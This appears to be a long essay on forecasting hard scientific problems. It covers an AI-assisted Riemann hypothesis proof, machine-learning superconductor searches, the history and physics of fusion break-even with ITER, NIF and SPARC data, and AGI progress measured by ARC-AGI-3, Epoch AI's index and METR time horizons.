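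Hours after Alpöge's release, mathematicians learned of a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His draft of about 900 pages is incomplete and takes a completely different approach from Alpöge's. Brian Conrad, his former thesis adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If the proof holds up, it would show that one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, much as Maynard's proof about prime gaps showed that Zhang's difficult step was unnecessary. Historians would then have to be careful about saying that the problem could not have been solved until AI was available.

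Forecasters did not expect this. Experienced forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. The solution of 17 problems from a list of 68 in three months shows that past waiting times were no longer a useful guide to when problems would be solved, although one surprise does not prove a 10 per cent forecast wrong.

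### Why laboratories gain less

AI has sped up the search for superconductors far less. In 2026 researchers used machine learning to find two new ones, YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂. Both are kagome metals, in which some of the atoms form triangles that meet at their corners. They superconduct only below 1 K, so they need more cooling than mercury, which was found to superconduct in 1911.

A computer can reject a faulty Lean proof without any human effort, and an AI system can try again at once. The system can also learn from millions of these results during training. For a superconductor, someone has to make the compound, remove impurities, cool it and measure both its resistance and its response to a magnetic field. LK-99 showed how easily an impurity can mislead people at this stage.

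Calculation cannot replace these steps, because the exponential in the BCS formula turns a small error in the strength of the attraction into a large error in Tc. The calculation also assumes that chemists can make the compound and that BCS theory applies to it, which is not true of the cuprates.

Suppose a laboratory can make and test one candidate a week, and 2 per cent of candidates superconduct. It will wait 50 weeks on average for a success. If an AI system suggests ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the wait stays the same. If it ranks them well enough that 10 per cent of those tested superconduct, the wait falls to ten weeks. Machine learning can therefore shorten the wait considerably by choosing better experiments, but shortening it further also requires the laboratory to work faster.

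In biology, Anthropic's announcement of an enzyme system that Claude had helped to discover led to a dispute over credit. The dispute affects estimates of how much AI speeds up research, because if biologists had already done most of the work, the speed of Claude's contribution is weak evidence of how long such a discovery takes from start to finish. Even if an AI system identifies the right enzyme immediately, people still have to produce it and test what it does.

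## Fusion energy: measured progress and missed dates

A laboratory may need only a week to make and test a new superconductor, but a large fusion experiment can take decades to plan and build. Physicists have tried since the 1950s to get useful energy by fusing light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, but no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid. They have kept careful records of how close each experiment came to producing useful energy, so researchers can check whether the field stalled or made hidden progress.

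Most of the leading experiments are designed for deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen:

$$\mathrm{D}+\mathrm{T}\rightarrow\mathrm{He}\,(3.5\ \text{MeV})+\mathrm{n}\,(14.1\ \text{MeV}).$$

When deuterium and tritium nuclei fuse, the resulting helium nucleus carries 20 per cent of the energy and the neutron 80 per cent. Because the deuterium and tritium nuclei repel each other, they fuse readily only above about 100 million degrees, where the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. A tokamak holds a thin plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, part of which comes from a current in the plasma. A stellarator produces nearly all of the field with external coils. Laser machines crush a small capsule of fuel, which burns in less than a billionth of a second before it flies apart.

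### Three kinds of break-even

In 1955 John Lawson, who worked at Britain's atomic research laboratory, calculated how good a plasma has to be. Suppose that it contains $n$ nuclei per cubic metre at a temperature $T$. The energy confinement time, $\tau_E$, is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it loses heat. The helium nuclei stay in the plasma and heat it, while the neutrons escape. Fusion gain, $Q$, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, so outside heating supplies $1/Q$ of the fusion power. If we ignore radiation, heating balances losses when

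$$\left(0.2+\frac1Q\right)\frac{n^2}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon=\frac{3nT}{\tau_E},$$

where $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and $\varepsilon$ is the 17.6 MeV from each reaction. Rearranging gives the triple product:

$$nT\tau_E=\frac{12\,T^2}{\left(0.2+1/Q\right)\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon}.$$

When $Q$ is infinite, the plasma stays hot without outside heating, a state called ignition. The Lawson criterion is the combination of temperature and $n\tau_E$ needed to reach it. At about 15 keV (kiloelectronvolts), or 170 million degrees, ignition requires a triple product of roughly $3\times10^{21}$ keV s/m³.

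Gain is a poor guide to how much of the work is done. At a fixed temperature, if the triple product is a fraction $x$ of the ignition value, the formula gives

$$Q=\frac{5x}{1-x}.$$

Improving a plasma from a thousandth to a hundredth of the ignition value raises the gain only from 0.005 to 0.05. A plasma at a third of the ignition value has a gain of 2.5, and one at two-thirds has a gain of 10. Anyone who waits for $Q=1$ will therefore see the gain change little for most of the time and then rise very rapidly.

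Scientific break-even means a gain of 1, counting only the energy delivered to the plasma or, for lasers, to the target. Engineering break-even is harder, because a plant must generate as much electricity as it uses. If the heating system delivers a share $a$ of its electricity to the fuel and the generators turn a share $b$ of the heat into electricity, this requires

$$Q=\frac{1}{ab}-1.$$

With $b$ at 40 per cent, a magnetic machine with 50 per cent efficient heating needs a gain of 4, and a laser machine with a 10 per cent efficient laser needs 24. At these gains, neither machine has any electricity left to sell. A practical plant probably needs a gain of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers, according to Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. With the same efficiencies, either plant would use about a quarter of its own electricity at the higher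 gains.

Commercial break-even also depends on what the plant costs, how often it breaks down and whether people will accept it. Wurzel and Hsu consider these factors as important as energy gain and warn against judging a design by its gain alone.

### Thirty years without a new tokamak record

The table's figures come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), which compiles results from published experiments. ZETA was a pinch, an early design that squeezed the plasma with its own current, and the others are tokamaks.

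| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | $9.0\times10^{14}$ |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | $2.0\times10^{16}$ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | $3.2\times10^{18}$ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | $1.2\times10^{20}$ |
| 1991 | JET, a European machine in Britain | $6.1\times10^{20}$ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | $7.9\times10^{20}$ |
| 2021 | JET | $2.2\times10^{20}$ |

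The record rose nearly 40,000-fold in the 26 years from T-3 to TFTR. It doubled about every 20 months, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. At that pace, a tokamak would have reached the ignition value by about 1999, but no tokamak in the 2025 compilation had beaten TFTR.

Even TFTR's record triple product overstates its performance, because the fuel was at 43 keV, far hotter than necessary, and extra temperature cannot make up for low density or poor confinement. The gain on that shot was 0.16. JET reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997, still the highest for any tokamak, with a triple product about 40 per cent lower than TFTR's.

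The plateau was mostly a result of problems with money and construction, and does not show that the physics had reached a limit. Physicists expected a larger machine or a stronger magnetic field to raise the triple product, but they did not finish a machine designed to beat TFTR and JET. As with computer chips, each improvement required more effort, but in fusion that effort had to go into a single enormous machine. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is nearly ten times the size of the largest existing one.

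Meanwhile, researchers made progress that the triple product does not measure. JET's last campaigns tested ways of running ITER rather than aiming for a record gain. The machine released 59 MJ (megajoules) of fusion energy in one shot in 2021 and 69 MJ in another in 2023, compared with 14 MJ in its record-gain shot of 1997. The 2023 shot had a gain of 0.37, and its 69 MJ is about 19 kilowatt-hours.

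Other machines have held plasmas for much longer, though without reaching such high gains. In early 2025 China's EAST tokamak held a plasma for 1,066 seconds and France's WEST held one for 1,337 seconds. That May, Germany's Wendelstein 7-X stellarator sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds. The triple product achieved in stellarators rose from $1.0\times10^{14}$ in an American machine in 1969 to $6.2\times10^{19}$ in Wendelstein 7-X in 2017, about a thirteenth of TFTR's record.

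### Ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can. The can gives off X-rays, which heat the outside of a fuel capsule and drive the rest inwards. The laboratory planned to achieve ignition by 2012 but fell far short. The table combines Wurzel and Hsu's data with the yields of the early campaigns from Callahan's *Achieving a burning plasma on the National Ignition Facility Laser* (2021).

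| Shots | Best fusion energy | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| First campaign, to 2012 | 2.5 kJ | 0.001 |
| "High-foot" campaign, from 2013 | 25 kJ | 0.01 |
| 2017 | 53 kJ | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 170 kJ | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.35 MJ | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

This is a clear case of hidden progress, because the yield had risen 540-fold before any shot reached a gain of 1. The eightfold rise between February and August 2021 came without more laser energy. The hot centre of the fuel had begun to heat itself faster than it lost heat, so the burn spread into the colder fuel around it. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* puts the energy the capsule absorbed at 250 kJ. The August shot therefore released about five times as much energy as the capsule absorbed, but still less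 than the laser had delivered to the target.

In this case even the triple product did not reflect the progress. A shot in 2017 had a slightly higher triple product than the August 2021 shot but released only a twenty-fifth as much energy. Fuel that ignites blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using the triple product for NIF after August 2021 and plot the gain instead.

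On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 MJ to the target, and fusion released 3.15 MJ. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to reach scientific break-even, but the facility drew more than 300 to 400 MJ from the grid, according to *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023). The fusion energy was about 1 per cent of the electricity used. With a laser this inefficient, engineering break-even would require a gain of about 400.

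The record of 8.6 MJ, which still stood in November 2026, came from a better capsule. Designers add a little tungsten to the carbon shell to keep X-rays from heating the fuel too early. In older capsules the tungsten layer had sharp edges, which made the shell more likely to mix with the fuel and cool it. Making the concentration rise and fall gradually produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). NIF exists mainly to support nuclear weapons research, and it can fire a few times a day at most. A power plant would need cheap capsules and a far more efficient laser that could fire several times a second.

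### A prerequisite from another field

Tokamak designers have long known that a stronger magnetic field would help. At temperatures between about 10 and 20 keV, $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ grows roughly as $T^2$, so the fusion power from each cubic metre is proportional to

$$n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle\propto(nT)^2,$$

the square of the plasma's pressure. A magnetic field $B$ exerts a pressure proportional to $B^2$, and a tokamak plasma becomes unstable if its own pressure is more than a small fraction $\beta$ of that. Power density therefore varies as $\beta^2B^4$. The field at the centre of the plasma will be 5.3 tesla in ITER and 12.2 tesla in SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. At the same $\beta$, the ratio of their power densities is

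$$\left(\frac{12.2}{5.3}\right)^4\approx 28.$$

SPARC's designers do not plan to use all of this advantage. In the projections that Wurzel and Hsu list, SPARC and ITER both reach 20 keV, but SPARC's plasma is four times as dense, which makes its power density 16 times as high. SPARC's plasma would also lose its heat nearly five times as fast because the machine is smaller, so the projected triple products are similar, at $6.2\times10^{21}$ for SPARC and $7.4\times10^{21}$ for ITER. These are the most optimistic figures for each machine, and SPARC's stated mission requires a gain of only 2.

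Alcator A was already running at a magnetic field of 8.7 tesla in 1978 with copper coils, but copper heats up and wastes a great deal of power. ITER's coils are made of niobium compounds, which superconduct only up to a limited field. The field reaches 12 tesla at the coils but weakens with distance, so it is less than half that at the centre of the plasma.

YBCO, the cuprate discovered in 1987, can carry large currents in much stronger fields if kept well below its critical temperature. But it is brittle and carries current well only if its crystals line up, so manufacturers had to learn to lay down a thin, aligned film of it or a related compound on kilometres of metal tape. Fujikura, the Japanese company that supplies CFS, has worked on this for more than 30 years, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*. In September 2021, CFS and the Massachusetts Institute of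 Technology ran a full-size coil of such tape at 20 tesla.

Strong superconducting magnets were therefore a missing prerequisite for a small, high-gain tokamak, though not for fusion in general, since ITER's design does not use them. Fusion researchers had little influence on when the superconducting tape became available. The triple product did not change between 1995 and 2021, but a forecaster who also followed the length and quality of the tape could have seen a new route opening.

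At the end of September 2026, CFS said that SPARC was nearly complete and that it would switch the machine on in 2027, having originally aimed for 2025 (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). As of December 2026, the company's claim that SPARC will reach a gain above 1 therefore rests on calculations and on experience with other tokamaks. Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) makes the case for the company, which expects SPARC to be the second machine to pass that mark.

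### What stronger magnets leave unsolved

The supply of tritium fuel is one remaining problem. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. At 17.6 MeV per reaction, a plant producing 1 gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kg of it a year. The world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, mostly from one type of fission reactor. A fusion plant must therefore make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it.

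Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons will miss the lithium and some tritium will decay or get stuck in the equipment, so the plant also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons. The nuclear reactions are well understood, but nobody has yet run a complete system that replaces all the tritium a plasma burns.

The neutrons also damage the machine. They knock atoms out of place in steel and produce gas inside it, which can make the steel brittle. Engineers cannot yet test materials under neutrons of the same energy and intensity that the materials would face over years in a power plant. The problem is harder in a compact machine, because more neutrons pass through each square metre of wall.

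Removing heat is another difficulty. ITER is meant to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating. The helium nuclei will leave 100 MW in the plasma, so together with the heating, 150 MW has to come out through the plasma's edge. Much of this lands on the divertor, a set of heat-resistant plates at the bottom of the chamber. ITER's managers have also switched the main wall from beryllium to tungsten because tungsten is more relevant to future power plants.

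The cost of a plant depends on all of these and on how often workers have to replace damaged parts. The tape is expensive too. Hephaestus Technologies says in *Hephaestus Exits Stealth Having Raised $17.2M to Supply Rare-Earth-Free HTS Superconductors* that the tape's manufacture is slow and costly to expand, though the company hopes to sell an alternative. CFS has ordered 10,000 km of tape for its power plants, about twice as much as SPARC contains, and has not disclosed the price.

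### Always thirty years away

According to an old joke, fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha was more hopeful, predicting that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran Lawson's laboratory, said he was 90 per cent certain that neutrons from ZETA came from fusion in a hot plasma. His scientists withdrew the claim within months. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, ZETA's triple product was about three million times too low for ignition.

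A 1976 US government plan was more careful, because it tied each date to a budget. With the largest budget, a demonstration power plant would start up in 1990. Three smaller budgets moved the date to 1993, 1998 and 2005, and with the smallest budget of all, practical fusion power might never arrive. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant at about the turn of the century, but did not provide the money. The yearly budget for magnetic fusion peaked at a little under $500 million in the mid-1980s and had fallen by about half by 1997, well below what the 1976 plan required for any of its dates.

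People who quote the 1976 dates as failed predictions leave out this condition. But the plan does not show that more money would have produced a power plant on time, since well-funded projects also missed their goals. TFTR was meant to reach scientific break-even, but its highest gain was 0.28. NIF cost $3.5 billion and reached its goal ten years late. With a larger budget in 1976, researchers would probably have built an ITER-sized machine much sooner and learned earlier whether it works.

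ITER's starting date has stayed about ten years away. In 2006 its partners expected a first plasma in 2016, and in 2016 they expected it in 2025. The current plan is to start research in 2034. ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, faulty components, the difficulty of building parts for the first time and over-optimistic planning. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* puts the extra cost at €5 billion.

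The nine-year slip since 2016 overstates the latest delay, because the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas the machine that starts in 2034 will have its divertor and other key parts. The target for full magnetic energy has slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the target for operation with deuterium and tritium by four, from 2035 to 2039.

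Construction has since gone better. Workers lowered the seventh of the vacuum vessel's nine sections into place on 25–26 November 2026, with gaps of about 5 cm on either side. *«Искусственное Солнце» собирают по сантиметрам* (2026) puts the project about half a year ahead of the 2024 plan. *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the ninth and last section reached the site that autumn. But two years on schedule are weak evidence that the next thirteen will be too, because the hardest parts of running the machine come later.

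### Which forecasts need a discovery

Private companies now give much earlier dates than governments. CFS, which has raised $4 billion since 2018, expects to connect a plant in Virginia to the grid in the early 2030s. Proxima Fusion, a German stellarator company, aims for net energy gain at about the same time, according to UA.News' *Proxima aims to be first to launch pilot fusion plant*. *300 маленьких магнитов и 12 больших* (2026) reports that Thea Energy, an American rival, hopes to open a stellarator power plant by 2035. Helion, another US company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

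The British government wants a prototype fusion plant by 2040. The closest thing to an independent forecast is a 2021 report by the US National Academies, which proposed a pilot plant between 2035 and 2040. That was a conditional target rather than an estimate of when a plant was most likely to run.

| Goal | Date given | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC switched on | 2027 | Finishing and testing a nearly complete machine |
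| Hephaestus: gain above 1 | 2030 | New superconductors and an unusual plasma shape |
| CFS: plant on the grid | Early 2030s | SPARC's results, then fuel, materials and heat |
| Proxima: net energy gain | Early 2030s | Building a much more powerful stellarator |
| Thea: power plant | By 2035 | Hundreds of adjustable magnets, then fuel and materials |
| ITER: deuterium–tritium operation | 2039 | Construction and commissioning |

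Only the Hephaestus goal clearly depends on a recent discovery. The company says it has made several new superconductors at laboratory scale, but it still has to manufacture them and build a reactor within four years. ITER and SPARC rely on physics that earlier tokamaks have tested, although no tokamak has produced a plasma that gets most of its heat from its own fusion, and such a plasma could behave in unexpected ways. Commercial plants may also need a discovery in materials if existing steels do not last long enough for a plant to be profitable.

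A date for commercial power is less reliable than a date for a gain above 1, because several things have to go right. Suppose that magnets, tritium breeding, wall materials and heat exhaust each have a 70 per cent chance of being ready by 2033, independently of one another. The chance that all four are ready is

$$0.7^4\approx 24\%.$$

CFS is trying to save time by working on these problems simultaneously. It ordered tape for its power plant before switching on SPARC. It also announced five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's plasma physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). This approach could bring the plant forward by years if SPARC performs as calculated, but otherwise the company could face expensive design changes.

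SPARC should provide useful evidence long before anyone sells fusion electricity. A gain well above 1 would end the thirty-year plateau in tokamak performance and show that strong magnets can substitute for much of a tokamak's size. It would be much weaker evidence of when a commercial plant will be ready, since SPARC will not breed its own tritium or expose its walls to years of neutron damage. If the plasma lost heat much faster than expected, that would matter more than a delay caused by a faulty pump or magnet, because it would also cast doubt on the design of the Virginia plant.

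## Artificial general intelligence: a stalled problem or a moving trend

AI researchers don't agree on a definition of AGI, whereas fusion researchers agree on what a gain of 1 means, even though they disagree about dates. Davidson's definition covers cognitive tasks done at no more than human cost, but others include physical work or measure how quickly a system learns something new. A stalled problem needs a well-defined goal, so AGI counts as one only after somebody has fixed a definition. A forecaster then has to decide which past problems it resembles. The closest match is the long stall in research on neural networks, the method behind today's AI systems.

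### Neural networks, 1956–2012

In 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Its organisers had hoped that about ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months. One early approach was the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had one layer of adjustable connections. A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, switches on when

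$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>b,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the strengths of the connections and $b$ is a threshold.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on what such networks cannot do. For example, no single unit can detect that exactly one of its two inputs is on. To respond to either input alone, it needs $w_1>b$ and $w_2>b$. To stay off when both inputs are off, it needs $b\ge 0$. But then $w_1+w_2>2b\ge b$, so it also switches on when both inputs are on.

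A second layer of units removes this limit, but researchers needed a way to train both layers. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the method in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Meanwhile, funding for AI fell sharply twice, in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when a boom in programs built from hand-written rules collapsed.

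In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. It had about 10,000 adjustable numbers and learned from about 7,000 digits. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had the same basic design, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

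This stall resembles the one in protein structure prediction. The central idea was decades old, but researchers lacked the data and computing power. AlexNet also used some newer tricks, such as randomly switching off units during training, but a group that knew them in 1989 would still have lacked the photographs and graphics processors. Neglect probably added a few years to the delay, since most researchers in the 1990s and 2000s preferred other methods. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, so the breakthrough was less sudden than it looked.

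Slow progress on a later benchmark fits the view that ideas matter too. In 2019 François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people solve in about 30 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts that making language models larger was not enough to solve them. The best entry in a 2020 contest scored about 20 per cent. Rapid progress came in late 2024, with models that reason at length before they answer. A missing idea had held up progress on these puzzles for about five years, rather than for decades.

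### A test that jumped and an index that climbed

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In this test, an AI system plays small games it has never seen on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells it the rules or the aim, so it has to experiment. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

If a typical human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system scores

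$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap a little above 1. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

These rules hide early progress. A system that finishes only the first level of each game, in four times as many actions as a person, scores

$$\frac{1}{15}\times\left(\frac14\right)^2\approx 0.4\%.$$

A system that finishes every level in as many actions as a person scores 100 per cent, and one that takes twice as many scores 25 per cent. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

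The way the systems play adds to the suddenness. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they won. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a leading system generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With that second harness, it scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many people compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that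 an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much of that gap came from the software. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is the fairer comparison, and is still very large.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose much more steadily over the same period. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. The method comes from school examinations, where different pupils may sit different papers. In simplified form, a model of capability $C$ should score

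$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

on a test of difficulty $D$, where $\alpha$ sets how steeply scores rise. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 160. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a model at 150 scores 2 per cent and a model at 170 scores 98 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the same two models score 27 and 73 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 15 points a year, models would go from 2 to 98 per cent on the steeper test in 16 months. The index would keep rising at its usual pace, because harder tests would still separate the models.

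A steep curve may not account for the whole jump on ARC-AGI-3. The index would have risen by about 7 points between March and September. A gain that small would raise the score from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent only if $\alpha$ were about 0.8, twice the value in the steep example. Astra may also have improved more at exploring unfamiliar games than at other things. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that some tests are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty cannot represent.

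A steadily rising index does not prove that progress is steady. Epoch AI's scale has no natural unit, so a gain of 15 points may not mean the same improvement each year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI shares this problem. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. So people who call progress sudden and people who call it smooth can both be describing the same models correctly.

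Some jumps have beaten explicit forecasts, however. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that by 2028 models could handle tasks that take a person 7 minutes. The paper's rough estimate for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with a more natural unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. If a task takes a person a time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the chance of success is roughly

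$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. In November 2026 it published an update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

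Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 more doublings. Models would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or around the start of 2030 if each takes seven months.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people has a fairly small effect on these dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months.

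Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so part of the earlier growth in time horizons required relatively little improvement in the models.

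The bigger doubt is that a computer can check most of the tasks automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them than on work where success is slow or hard to judge. METR's update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

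Real research work also gives much shorter horizons. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's formula to these figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubles every five months, which is close to METR's pace, but it starts from a much lower level. The length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, which matters more to someone who needs reliable work, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are crude estimates from two points each, and the researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But the slow growth at 80 per cent is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most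 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI does in practice.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Artificial general intelligence differs from superconductivity and the other problems in this history because partial solutions can do some of the remaining research. A better AI system can write code and run experiments for the people who build its successor.

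The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Those figures imply that, without AI's help, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

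The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

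The apparent rate of progress also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one step up in 2026 and otherwise a constant rate. That may be why Epoch AI's index shows no comparable acceleration.

Repeated doublings of speed would change the nature of the forecast, while a single doubling would only bring a distant goal closer. Suppose progress starts at 15 points a year and its speed doubles with every 15 points gained. The first 15 points take about nine months, the next 15 about four, and the 15 after that about two. After 17 months the index would be infinite, so the assumption must fail before then. Grace found a similar curve for the size of naval ships, and it did not last either.

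METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. OpenAI's figures suggest where one could be. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Its researchers also said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind Astra. If coming up with ideas becomes the slowest step in research, faster coding will speed up progress less and less.

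### Four views of what comes next

People who extrapolate the trends think that more computing power and AI-assisted research will lead to AGI. They can point to neural networks, which for decades lacked mainly data and computing power. They expect judgement to improve as well, but later than coding.

LeCun, whose 1989 network became the model for AlexNet, disagrees. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he does not consider large language models a viable route to human-level intelligence. Sceptics name several missing abilities, including planning at several levels of detail, learning from video and learning from few examples. Another is continual learning, since a language model's connections stay fixed after training and it cannot build up experience in a job as a new employee does. If solving these problems takes new discoveries, the date of AGI is as hard to forecast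 as the discovery of the cuprates was in 1985.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did far better when its software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, so good record-keeping can replace some of what continual learning would provide. But the games last minutes and have fixed rules, while an employee learns over months in a job whose aims change. The foundation says the result does not show that Astra is AGI.

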